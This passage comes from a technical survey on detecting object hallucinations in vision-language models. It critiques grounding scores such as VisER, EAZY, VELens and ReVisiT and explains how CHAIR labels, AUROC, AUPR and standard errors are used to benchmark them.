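The gate makes the largest difference, but the similarity it improves on may be unusually weak here. Park and Li obtained 0.793 with a nearly identical global similarity for the same 7B model on a larger sample. They took the prompt token's hidden state from layer 32 and the word's from layer 31, whereas VisER takes both from layer 31. The gate might add less to a similarity that works better on its own.

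Adding Visual Reliance to Visual Evidence raises the AUROC by 0.023 for the 7B model and 0.038 for the 13B model. This supports the claim that the two halves contain different information, though Visual Evidence alone provides most of VisER's accuracy.

The AUROC reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B is also slightly inconsistent. When the researchers varied the settings, it peaked at 0.8566, with α at about 0.4 and ten prefix tokens, but the main results give 0.8617 for the same settings and dataset. The researchers do not explain the gap, which is more than a fifth as large as the improvement from adding Visual Reliance. With 416 hallucinated mentions, chance alone can move an AUROC by nearly 0.02 in either direction, though comparisons between versions are more reliable than that if they use the same mentions.

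### A gate that closes only halfway

Evidence is a sum of probabilities and cannot be negative, so the gate cannot fall below 0.5. A word with no evidence in the image tokens still keeps half its similarity. Suppose an absent object has a similarity of 0.9 and no evidence, while a real object has a similarity of 0.5 and average evidence. Their Visual Evidence scores are 0.45 and 0.37, so the absent object ranks higher. However much evidence a word has, it cannot rank above a word with at least twice its similarity.

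Hasanebrahimi and colleagues say they limited the gate's range on purpose, because they consider the similarity already useful and think the gate should adjust it rather than suppress it completely. This choice has some support. The logit lens can miss an object that the image tokens represent, and a gate that closed fully would then reduce a real object's Visual Evidence to zero. Comparing the limited gate directly with one that runs from 0 to 1 would show whether the limit helps.

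The gate varies less than its range allows. It averaged 0.686 for grounded mentions and 0.559 for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.667 and 0.549 in the 13B model. With a similarity of 0.6 and α = 0.4, the 7B model's difference of 0.127 changes the final score by only 0.03. The gate still greatly improved the AUROC, which is possible because a small adjustment can reorder many mentions if most similarities are close together.

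The averages also suggest the evidence is very uneven. A word with average evidence has a gate of 0.73, but even the grounded mentions averaged less. A few mentions probably have far more evidence than the rest, while many real objects have little.

Some of this unevenness may come from object size. VisER adds up the probabilities across image tokens, so a sofa with a probability of 0.3 at each of 100 tokens has evidence of 30, while a frisbee with 0.7 at each of four tokens has 2.8, and VisER applies the same τ to both words. A separate scale for each word, like the reference levels in ReWEIGH, might help, but it would need examples of every object name.

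The formula also lowers an object's score as the evidence for it gets stronger if the similarity is negative, which is possible for a cosine. With a similarity of −0.1, for example, opening the gate from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers Visual Evidence from −0.05 to −0.09. The mathematical analysis by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assumes that similarities are not negative, so it doesn't cover this case. VisER could avoid the problem by using the rescaled similarity here, as it does in Visual Reliance.

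### Prefix support compares words, not computations

An input embedding is the same in every sentence, so prefix support measures how much the object's name resembles earlier words, not whether those words made the model choose it. In "a plate, a knife and a fork", resemblance and influence may coincide, because "plate" and "knife" are related to "fork" and also make it likely. In "A dog leaps to catch a frisbee", the whole phrase makes "frisbee" likely, but the embeddings of "leaps" and "catch" may not be similar to that of "frisbee". Word order does not affect prefix support, and negation barely does, so "no knife" supports "fork" almost as much as "a knife".

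Prefix support can also penalise words that the image fully supports. If a caption mentions a dog and then calls it a puppy, the similarity between the two words raises the prefix support for "puppy" and lowers its Visual Reliance. The formula also does not count any image evidence that influenced "puppy" through "dog".

Image support is not purely visual either, because the word's hidden state also reflects the prefix. Visual Reliance compares a similarity between hidden states with a similarity between fixed word vectors. These are different kinds of measurement, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that the image and the prefix contributed equally.

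If prefix support is at least κ times image support, Visual Reliance is at most 1 / (1 + κ). For the hallucinated mention in the worked example, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, so the limit is 0.44. This bound follows directly from the formula, so it does not show how often hallucinated words have more prefix support than image support, or whether prefix support reflects the text's real influence.

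### Longer prefixes contain more similar words

Prefix support also tends to increase as the caption gets longer. An object named after 11 tokens has only 11 possible matches, so the average of the best ten includes nearly all of them, even function words. After 80 tokens, VisER averages the ten best matches out of 80. Once a prefix has ten tokens, adding more can raise the average for the same object name but never lower it. Visual Reliance is therefore likely to fall as a caption goes on, even if the image support stays the same.

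A score that falls with position could help detect hallucinations for a reason unrelated to whether a word came from the image or from textual priors. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, as *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) also reports, so they would tend to get lower scores.

However, a long prefix may influence what the model writes as well as mark a late position. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) attributes the higher risk of hallucination to a greater reliance on context for coherence and completeness, not to length itself. If that is right, a measure of textual influence should rise in some later parts of a caption. But VisER's prefix support can rise there even when the added words have no influence on the object.

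The similarity term in Visual Evidence may depend on position too. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, GLSim rated the object as less likely to be hallucinated. They also tried replacing those sentences with uninformative text, and from the comparison attributed about 67 per cent of the change to position. They did not test VisER, which uses nearly the same similarity as GLSim but lacks its local part. Their result is a reason to check VisER for the same effect, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from it.

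### A resemblance to the gain from the image

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues connect Visual Reliance to the gain from the image, the difference between a word's log-probability with and without the picture. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the log-odds of Visual Reliance have a similar form:

log [Visual Reliance / (1 − Visual Reliance)] = log(image support) − log(prefix support)

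Like the gain, Visual Reliance subtracts a textual quantity from one that involves the image. Its two quantities, image support and prefix support, are average similarities, and VisER does not estimate the word's probability with or without the picture. The researchers acknowledge this and maintain that Visual Reliance still makes the same comparison between sources, but they did not check how closely it agrees with the measured gain word by word.

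The log-odds of Visual Reliance and the gain can differ greatly in size. In the worked example, the log-odds are 0.29 for the grounded mention and −0.22 for the hallucinated one. If the rescaling adds 1 to the cosine and divides by 2, as is usual, unrelated vectors have a similarity of 0.5. If both supports are between 0.5 and 1, Visual Reliance stays between 0.33 and 0.67, and its log-odds stay between −0.69 and 0.69. The gain for "frisbee" is 1.10, which is outside that range.

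This difference can help with predictable words such as "fork". The text alone already makes "fork" highly probable, which limits the gain. Image support has no such limit and could be higher when the image shows a fork than when it doesn't. Related words such as "plate" and "knife" would lower Visual Reliance in both cases, but the score might still distinguish a real fork from an invented one where the gain could not.

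Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether the two halves respond as intended to changes in the image and the prefix. They take the results to support their account of VisER, "without claiming calibrated causal attribution". A Visual Reliance of 0.57 therefore does not mean that the image caused 57 per cent of the word's probability, or even that the word would have been less likely without the image.

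### Settings and practical limits

VisER requires no training, but several of its settings differ between models. Across the six models for which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list settings, α ranges from 0.20 to 0.50, and the layer used for the word's hidden state ranges from 27 to 38. All six use ten prefix tokens. The number of prefix tokens matters little in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the AUROC rose only from 0.8485 with two tokens to 0.8566 with ten, then levelled off.

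The layers for the image tokens matter more. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, later layers gave better results, and the last layer, 32, gave the best. A new model would need its own layers and α, and choosing them by AUROC requires mentions already labelled as real or hallucinated. The unlabelled photographs are enough only to set τ.

For an object name with several tokens, VisER uses the first. The researchers compared this with two alternatives:

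| Token used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.862 | 0.838 |
| Last | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.851 | 0.832 |

The first token is a reasonable default for these models, though averaging is almost as good. The last token does noticeably worse, so the result depends on how the tokeniser splits a name.

VisER also scores only the first mention of an object. If a caption mentions a fork twice, the second "fork" has an exact match in the prefix, which would raise its prefix support even if the fork is real. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B usually mentions hallucinated objects only once but repeats real ones more often. The model also attended more to the image at first mentions than at later ones, including when the object was hallucinated. Mixing first and later mentions would therefore make it harder to tell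 whether a detector responds to grounding or to repetition. The drawback of VisER's rule is that later mentions get no score, even if they refer to a different object of the same kind.

AUROC measures only the ranking, so flagging hallucinations also requires a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would separate the two mentions in the worked example, but 0.5 has no special meaning, and a model with a different α would have scores on a different scale.

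The formulas require hidden states and word embeddings, so VisER does not work through an interface that returns only text. Computing VisER after captioning with LLaVA-1.5-7B took a peak of 13.3 gigabytes of GPU memory, the same as computing the word's log-probability.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested VisER only on whether named objects were present, mostly using the fixed object categories of MSCOCO and Pascal VOC. A high score for "frisbee" does not show whether the frisbee is red or whether the dog has caught it. The researchers describe VisER as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating it as a guarantee of accuracy where safety is at stake.

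## Does support from the image make a word true?

A word can come from the image and still be wrong. The false "ski" in the skateboarding picture was one example, and EAGLE traced a false "snowboard" to a surfboard by removing image regions. The model can also write something wrong when the image tokens contain the right answer. A score that only compares the influence of the image and the text cannot identify either failure by itself.

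### A few image tokens behind a false object

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis. The model also mentioned apples and oranges, which were not there. The researchers found the 14 image tokens to which the two false words attended most and replaced them with zeros. The new description left out the apples and oranges and now mentioned the kiwis. Zeroing just three of the tokens had the same effect. All three lay over a papaya, and the logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange".

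A comparison of image and text support would probably rate these apples as grounded. VisER's gate might also miss them, because the image tokens support the false word.

EAZY, the method built on this finding, needs a layer where attention points to objects and not to sinks. Che and colleagues measured how much of an object word's attention to the image fell inside the object's bounding box in 500 MSCOCO photographs. In LLaVA-1.5, the share exceeded 55 per cent from layers 10 to 25 and peaked at layer 15. For each object in a description, EAZY sets to zero the five image tokens that receive the most attention at layer 15, then has the model describe the picture again. If the object is missing from the new description, EAZY classifies it as a hallucination. Unlike EAGLE's search for the causes of errors, EAZY does not require the correct answer.

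The test used 200 photographs chosen because LLaVA reliably hallucinated objects in them. Zeroing five tokens per false object removed 74 per cent of the false objects. Zeroing eight removed about 80 per cent, while doing the same for real objects removed about 10 per cent.

Zeros are an unfamiliar input, so the researchers also tried other replacements. An average image token removed 67 per cent of the false objects, a random token from the same picture 63 per cent and a neighbouring token 61 per cent. Most of the effect does not depend on using zeros. However, all four versions changed the same positions. Changing random positions would show whether any small disturbance tends to remove false objects. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of diagrams, includes such a control, comparing the positions where a probe performs well with random ones.

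Object size may also explain part of the difference. A sofa covers many image tokens, so the model can still recognise it without five of them. Che and colleagues found that the real objects EAZY removed tended to be small or at the edge of the picture, such as a ball on the ground. EAZY may therefore detect support concentrated in a few tokens, which is common for false objects but also occurs for small real ones.

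### Detecting and correcting with EAZY

On the same 200 photographs, EAZY correctly classified 78.8 per cent of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, compared with 62.6 per cent for Internal Confidence. EAZY's accuracy was 71.9 per cent for LLaVA-Next and 69.0 per cent for Shikra.

The descriptions of these photographs mention 284 false objects and 333 real ones, a far higher share of false objects than usual. EAZY caught about 73 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's false objects and wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the real ones, based on the published figures. If the same rates held in ordinary descriptions, where about 14 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions are false, more than half of the flagged objects would be real.

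To correct a description, EAZY first zeroes the most-attended image tokens for all the named objects at once and identifies which objects disappear from the description. It then restores the image, zeroes only the tokens for those objects and generates the final description. In LLaVA-1.5, this zeroes an average of 9 of the 576 image tokens. The table shows percentages before and after EAZY is applied, for descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photographs and for yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark.

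| Model | Descriptions with a false object | False mentions | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.6 → 38.8 | 14.4 → 11.4 | 81.4 → 85.0 |
| Shikra | 55.8 → 26.6 | 15.4 → 8.9 | 80.9 → 81.0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 32.8 → 26.8 | 9.1 → 8.3 | 83.8 → 84.9 |

The improvement in descriptions is large, especially for Shikra. But the comparison doesn't include the share of real objects that the corrected descriptions still name, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 reached 84.7 per cent with beam search alone, nearly as high as with EAZY.

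Blanking the corresponding patches of the photograph worked almost as well as zeroing the tokens, though 39.0 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still contained a false object. This suggests that the misleading cue is already in the picture, not only in the adapter or the language model.

### Do images cause most hallucinations?

Che and colleagues estimate that "visual bias" accounts for 80 per cent of hallucinated objects, because 20 per cent of the original false objects remained after they added strong noise to the photographs. EAZY could not remove 43 per cent of those that remained, so they attribute 8.6 per cent of all the hallucinated objects (0.20 × 0.43) to the language prior and the last 11.4 per cent to other causes.

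The estimate probably overstates the image's influence, because the model wrote a new description of the noisy picture. Suppose it recognises a sink, writes "sink" and then adds a toothbrush because sinks and toothbrushes often appear together in text. With enough noise, it may stop mentioning the sink and therefore the toothbrush. The calculation counts this toothbrush as visual bias, although the immediate cause was the word "sink". The noisy pictures also produced shorter descriptions, which are less likely to mention any given object. Keeping the text fixed and measuring the probability of "toothbrush" at the same point with each picture would avoid both problems.

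Some of the examples are also ambiguous. LLaVA mistook a microwave for a television and a black notebook for a laptop, plausibly because they look alike. When it mentioned a baseball glove that wasn't in the image, the attention for that word was on a baseball. A baseball doesn't look much like a glove, but the two often occur together, so the model may have recognized the ball and added the glove because of an association learned in training.

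### Reading the right answer from the image tokens

Veikherman and colleagues use a probe called VELens to estimate how often models fail to use the right evidence. The probe checks for evidence of both an object and its attribute, such as a traffic light and the colour red.

For the attribute, VELens applies the logit lens to every image token inside the object's box. It compares the rank of the correct value with the ranks of the other values in the same category, which has 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes:

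evidence at an image token = share of competing words that rank below the correct word

Suppose that at one token "green" ranks 90th in the vocabulary, "red" 120th, "yellow" 300th and "blue" 2,000th. Red ranks above two of its three competitors, so the evidence for red is 0.67. The dozens of unrelated words that rank higher don't affect this value. VELens averages these values over the box to get one number per layer, and a small classifier combines the layers' numbers into a decision.

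The object word competes with all other words in the vocabulary. The classifier learns to distinguish the layer scores inside the box from those outside it, where the object is absent. VELens reports the evidence as present only if it finds both the object and the attribute.

The table gives AUROCs for recognising the correct attribute, followed by the estimated causes of errors.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
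|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colour | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Errors of use (evidence present) | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Errors of perception (evidence missing) | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Lower bound on errors of use | 77.5% | 61.0% |

Veikherman and colleagues report that errors of use dominate for all three attributes. Internal Confidence, which uses one maximum probability instead of ranks at every layer, recognised colour with an AUROC of only 0.79 in LLaVA and 0.78 in Qwen. A probe based on attention from the question located the object with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.96, but was much worse than VELens at identifying the attribute. Attention can therefore be good for locating the relevant tokens without showing what they represent.

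### How the bounds work

VELens can make mistakes, so the researchers also derived limits on the true share of errors of use, μ. The probe will report no evidence in some errors of use, where it overlooks the evidence, and in some errors of perception, where there is none to find. Counting only the second group gives

P(none found) ≥ P(none found, if evidence is missing) × (1 − μ)

and therefore

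μ ≥ 1 − P(none found) / P(none found, if evidence is missing)

The last probability is unknown, because nobody can tell for certain which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add 30 per cent noise to the object, a level at which a person can still recognise it. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least as often when the evidence is really missing.

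For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors. The published lower bound implies that it found none in about 69 per cent of the noisy versions. Dividing 15.6 by 69 gives about 22.5 per cent, so at least 77.5 per cent would be errors of use. An upper bound can be calculated the same way from pictures in which everything except the object is blurred, but it is less informative because the blurring raised the detection rate only from 86.5 to 88.8 per cent.

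The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption about noise. A model may recognise a banana but fail to represent this one's colour. The image tokens may still rank "yellow" first because bananas are usually yellow, and if yellow is correct, the probe will wrongly detect evidence of the colour. Covering the whole banana with noise also hides what the object is, so the noise test may understate how often this happens. At the rate measured with noise, the probe wrongly detects evidence in about 31 per cent of the errors where evidence is missing. If the true figure were 60 per cent, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 61 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would fall to 22 per cent.

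Some supposed errors may also be disagreements about labels. The researchers merged similar colour labels, so beige counts as white and golden as yellow. A model that calls a beige wall brown is marked wrong, while a classifier trained on the merged labels can learn to label beige as white. Such cases would increase the apparent share of unused evidence.

### True objects that remain likely

Cho and Kim (2025) make a related argument in *Revisit What You See*. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and examined 190 steps at which it named an object that was not in the photograph. At 63.2 per cent of these steps, a word for an object that was in the photograph ranked among the model's 50 most likely tokens. At 95.8 per cent, one ranked among the top 500, or 0.33 per cent of the vocabulary. Cho and Kim conclude that the model retains visual grounding even when it hallucinates.

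The text could also explain these rankings. When the next word in a sentence should name an object, many common objects become likely, and the list of true objects includes ones the description has already mentioned. A picture of a kitchen will usually contain something that descriptions of kitchens often mention.

Cho and Kim's own control supports this concern. They removed the image, gave the model the same text, and compared the most likely true object with the most likely false one. Their calculation covered only 176 object words, so the probabilities below are shares within that set.

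| Steps | Image | Most likely true object | Most likely false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | with | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| all | without | 21.8% | 22.7% |
| false object named | with | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| false object named | without | 30.3% | 35.2% |

Across all steps, the image shifted the balance towards true objects. At the steps where the model hallucinated, the image raised both probabilities slightly and had no statistically significant effect on the difference between them (p = 0.95). With only 190 steps, a small effect could have been missed. Still, the high ranks of true objects are weak evidence that the image was supporting them at those steps.

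ReVisiT, Cho and Kim's decoding method, is designed to make better use of the image tokens. At each step it keeps only the words that are already plausible under the model's output distribution. It then finds the image token whose logit-lens distribution over those words is closest to the model's own and adds that token's log-probabilities to the model's. With ReVisiT, the share of MSCOCO descriptions that named an object not in the image fell from 53.8 to 50.6 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 35.2 to 29.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 29.4 to 27.6 for InternVL3-8B. The F1 score, which also counts the real objects named, rose by about one point for each model.

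These gains show that the image tokens contain information that ordinary decoding does not fully use. But choosing the image token that agrees most with the model's prediction could reinforce an error. If the model is about to write "apple" and an image token over the papaya also favours "apple", ReVisiT may choose that token and make the false word more likely.

### Readable does not mean available

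A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a hidden state, which may differ from what the model can use. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, notes that a probe may rely on correlated features. As a safeguard, *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) trains a second probe on shuffled labels. If the real probe does no better, its success may come from memorising patterns. This control can show that the information is in the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) therefore also masks parts of the input and checks whether the model's answers get worse.

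Evidence in the image tokens may also become readable too late to affect the answer. The next word depends only on the last token's final state, so an image token's state after the last layer has no effect on it. VELens combines all layers, and in Qwen2.5-VL the evidence for colours and objects rises sharply near the end. ReVisiT's analysis of image tokens relies on the last layer. Earlier states must have contained the same information in some form, since later states are computed from them, but perhaps not in a form that the text tokens could use.

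*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) froze an object's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards during a spatial task. This reduced the model's confidence in the correct attribute, so some of the later changes to image tokens affect the answer.

Veikherman and colleagues answer such doubts with the bounds and with a test in which they raised the model's attention to the object. They multiplied the attention weights of the object's tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12 per cent of those in which it had not, but made 4.7 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The model may need a different intervention to use that evidence, or some of it may be unusable.

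A probe can also miss evidence that the model uses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five concepts on which a model answered at least 93 per cent of questions correctly while none of three probes exceeded 67 per cent. Three of the concepts describe parts of a person, such as hair or skin, that cover only a few image tokens. The probes averaged over the whole object, which may have diluted the information. A probe's failure to detect a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to perceive it.

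### The blue banana

Swapping hidden states between two pictures gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana that a model may call yellow. They compared each model's hidden states for the blue banana with those for an ordinary one. In most models, the hidden states differed by about the same amount whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models represent the colour they are shown but sometimes answer with the object's usual colour anyway.

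They then copied hidden states from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. In the nine models tested this way, copying all tokens at one layer changed the answer from the pictured colour to the usual one in 60 to 84 per cent of examples. Copying only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while copying only the text tokens changed at most 2 per cent of answers.

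This is good evidence that the image tokens determined the answers that changed. But the model had originally named the unusual colour in those answers, so the experiment explains the model's successes better than its failures. Copying only the last token changed at most 1 per cent of answers, yet the researchers use that token to define the distances between hidden states. A difference that is easy to measure at the last token may therefore have almost no effect on the answer, because the model can still get the colour from the image tokens in later layers.

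Attempts to correct the failures worked less well. Steering the hidden states towards the pictured colour improved accuracy by at most 3.8 per cent and made some models worse.

### Which scores detect which cases?

The following table shows separately whether evidence is present, whether the image was used, and whether the word is true. "Evidence present" means that the image tokens contain specific information about the correct answer. "Image used" means that something in the image, specific or not, caused the model to produce the word. Several examples are invented. The last column gives the results expected from scores that work as intended.

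| Evidence present | Image used | Word true | Example | What the scores would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | a clearly visible frisbee | high image contrast and high logit-lens evidence |
| yes | yes | no | kiwis and a papaya described as apples | high contrast; zeroing a few tokens may expose the error |
| yes | no | yes | a visible fork, named because of "a plate, a knife and a" | low contrast, but high logit-lens evidence |
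| yes | no | no | a blue banana called yellow | low or negative contrast; VELens finds "blue" if given the right answer |
| no | yes | yes | a blurred frisbee, guessed from a leaping dog | high contrast, low evidence; the map highlights the dog |
| no | yes | no | a tiny skateboard called a ski because of the rider's posture | high contrast, low evidence; the map highlights the rider |
| no | no | yes | a hidden fork, guessed from the text | low contrast and low evidence |
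| no | no | no | an unreadable traffic light called green because the text mentions moving cars | low contrast and low evidence |

A two-sided score can separate the ski from the clearly visible frisbee, because only the frisbee has specific evidence. But it cannot reliably separate the ski from the blurred frisbee, or the hidden fork from the traffic light, because the model inferred all four from the surroundings. In each of these two pairs, one word is correct, and finding out which requires a better view of the scene or a person who knows what was there.

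## How are grounding scores tested on hallucination benchmarks?

Most hallucination benchmarks record only whether a word is true, so researchers use them to test how well a grounding score separates true mentions from false ones. In the standard test, a model describes a few hundred MSCOCO photographs. Researchers extract the objects it names, label each as grounded or hallucinated, compute the grounding score for each, and summarise the results as AUROC and AUPR.

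### Labelling the objects in a caption

The labels usually come from CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues designed it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) for captioning models that predate today's VLMs. It covers the 80 object categories that annotators outlined in MSCOCO. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to assign words to categories. For example, "player" becomes "person", and *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) lists "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" as words that become "dog". A special rule prevents "hot dog" from also counting as a dog.

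Suppose a model writes "A player eats a hot dog while a poodle waits beside a bench and a lamp". CHAIR finds a person, a hot dog, a dog and a bench, but ignores the lamp because it belongs to none of the 80 categories. If the photograph's list contains only a person, a hot dog and a dog, the bench counts as hallucinated. Because CHAIR records the poodle only as a dog, it counts as correct even if the dog in the photograph is a chihuahua.

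The list of true objects combines the annotators' outlines with the captions people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced false alarms. The outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and caption writers leave out many of the objects they see.

CHAIR was originally a way to compare models by the share of object mentions that are false and the share of captions that contain a false object. Detector tests instead use its label for each mention, as *MetaToken* (2024) did for an early trained detector.

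The prompt affects how many false mentions there are to detect. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and for "a brief description" of the same kind of photograph. The second prompt raised the average caption length from 64 to 91 and the share of false mentions from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent. CHAIR, the labelling program, also makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o because it often missed words or returned too many in ambiguous cases, so their AUROCs are not directly comparable with those based on CHAIR labels.

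Rohrbach and colleagues also made an early attempt to separate errors that came from the image from those that came from the text. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food with broccoli, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model predicted "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The caption wrongly mentioned a fork, which agreed better with the language model's predictions. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the language model. But both predictors were separate from the captioning model, so they measured what the image or the text made plausible, not what the captioning model had used.

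### Eight detectors on the same captions

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared VisER with seven other detectors on the same captions and object mentions. Each VLM described 500 photographs in detail, always choosing the most likely next token. The table gives the average AUROC for two groups of VLMs. The first group is LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and the second is LLaVA-1.5-13B, InternVL3-8B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2.5-VL.

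| Detector | Signal | MSCOCO, first group | Pascal VOC, first group | MSCOCO, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | spread of next-word probabilities | 0.603 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Log-probability | probability of the word | 0.630 | 0.584 | 0.664 |
| Contextual Lens | similarity to an image token | 0.735 | 0.712 | 0.759 |
| Internal Confidence | logit lens | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.676 |
| SVAR | attention to the image | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.701 |
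| PAS | attention to the prefix | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| GLSim | similarity to the scene and to image tokens | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| VisER | image evidence and image against prefix | 0.849 | 0.839 | 0.817 |

VisER had the highest AUROC for all eight models on MSCOCO and for three of the four on Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object categories. The exception was MiniGPT-4, where SVAR reached 0.826 and VisER 0.803.

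The order of the older detectors is much less stable. GLSim leads them in the first group, but PAS and Contextual Lens both overtake it in the second. Internal Confidence falls below entropy. Scores also differ widely between the models being averaged. For example, SVAR reached 0.859 for MiniGPT-4 but only 0.597 for Shikra.

Part of VisER's lead could come from its settings, which vary between models, while SVAR used layers 5 to 18 for every model, following the original method. The paper lists VisER's settings but does not explain how the researchers chose them. If they chose them using the test mentions, the comparison would favour VisER.

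The model's decoding method also affects how well these scores detect hallucinations. With beam search on LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.826 and GLSim's from 0.841 to 0.765, while PAS stayed at about 0.82. This left VisER only 0.003 ahead of the next best detector. With two kinds of random sampling, VisER's AUROC stayed close to 0.86.

Results from different papers are harder to compare. Contextual Lens reached 0.709 for LLaVA-1.5-7B here but 0.793 in Chen, Yang and colleagues' comparison of internal signals, which also used MSCOCO. That gap is four times VisER's lead over GLSim for the same model, so a new detector needs to be tested on the same mentions as the detectors it is compared with.

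### What an AUPR of 0.97 means

The same comparison reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With grounded mentions as the positive class, precision is the share of mentions scoring above a cut-off that are grounded, and recall is the share of all grounded mentions that score above it. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of grounded mentions in the data. For LLaVA-NeXT, which had 1,173 grounded and 157 hallucinated mentions, this is 1,173 / 1,330, or 0.882.

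The next table compares the published MSCOCO results for each model in the first group with the chance level calculated from that model's mention counts.

| Model | Grounded | Hallucinated | Chance AUPR | Entropy AUPR | VisER AUPR | VisER AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,510 | 416 | 0.784 | 0.877 | 0.954 | 0.862 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1,173 | 157 | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.814 |
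| InstructBLIP | 1,582 | 556 | 0.740 | 0.843 | 0.948 | 0.857 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1,169 | 226 | 0.838 | 0.824 | 0.964 | 0.863 |

VisER has its highest AUPR on LLaVA-NeXT, even though its AUROC is lowest there. This is because LLaVA-NeXT makes fewer false mentions, which raises any detector's AUPR. Entropy's AUPR of 0.824 on MiniGPT-4 is below chance.

Making hallucinated mentions the positive class would be more informative for someone who wants to find errors. The chance level for LLaVA-NeXT would then be 0.118, and precision would be the share of flagged mentions that are hallucinated. Because AUROC does not depend on the proportions of the two classes, it does not show how many false alarms a user would get.

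### How much of a lead could be chance?

The scarcity of hallucinated mentions also limits the precision of an AUROC. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates its standard error, the typical size of the variation from one sample to another:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (g − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (g × h)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the AUROC, g is the number of grounded mentions and h is the number of hallucinated ones. Q₁ estimates how often two grounded mentions both score above one hallucinated mention, and Q₂ estimates how often one grounded mention scores above two hallucinated ones.

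For VisER, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.008 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.014 on LLaVA-NeXT. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. Treating hallucinated mentions as the positive class leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the standard errors to 0.012 and 0.021.

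The formula also treats every mention as independent, although the 1,926 mentions in the LLaVA-1.5-7B test come from 500 captions. A model that misidentifies an office as a kitchen may also describe a sink, an oven and a refrigerator that aren't there. These related errors provide less information than the same number of errors from separate photographs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

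Comparing two detectors on the same mentions reduces the uncertainty in their difference, because much of the variation cancels. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER's AUROC is 0.021 higher than GLSim's. This difference is 1.7 standard errors if the two AUROCs vary independently, but 2.4 if their correlation is 0.5.

A better estimate would come from repeatedly sampling photographs with replacement, keeping all the mentions from each photograph together, and recalculating the difference between the detectors each time. The VisER comparison doesn't include intervals calculated this way. VisER's lead of 0.003 over SVAR on MiniGPT-4 is too small to distinguish from chance, but VisER came first on all eight models, which makes an average advantage more credible.

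### Yes/no questions are a different task

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to test models with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", which removes the need to extract objects from captions. The usual version has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones.

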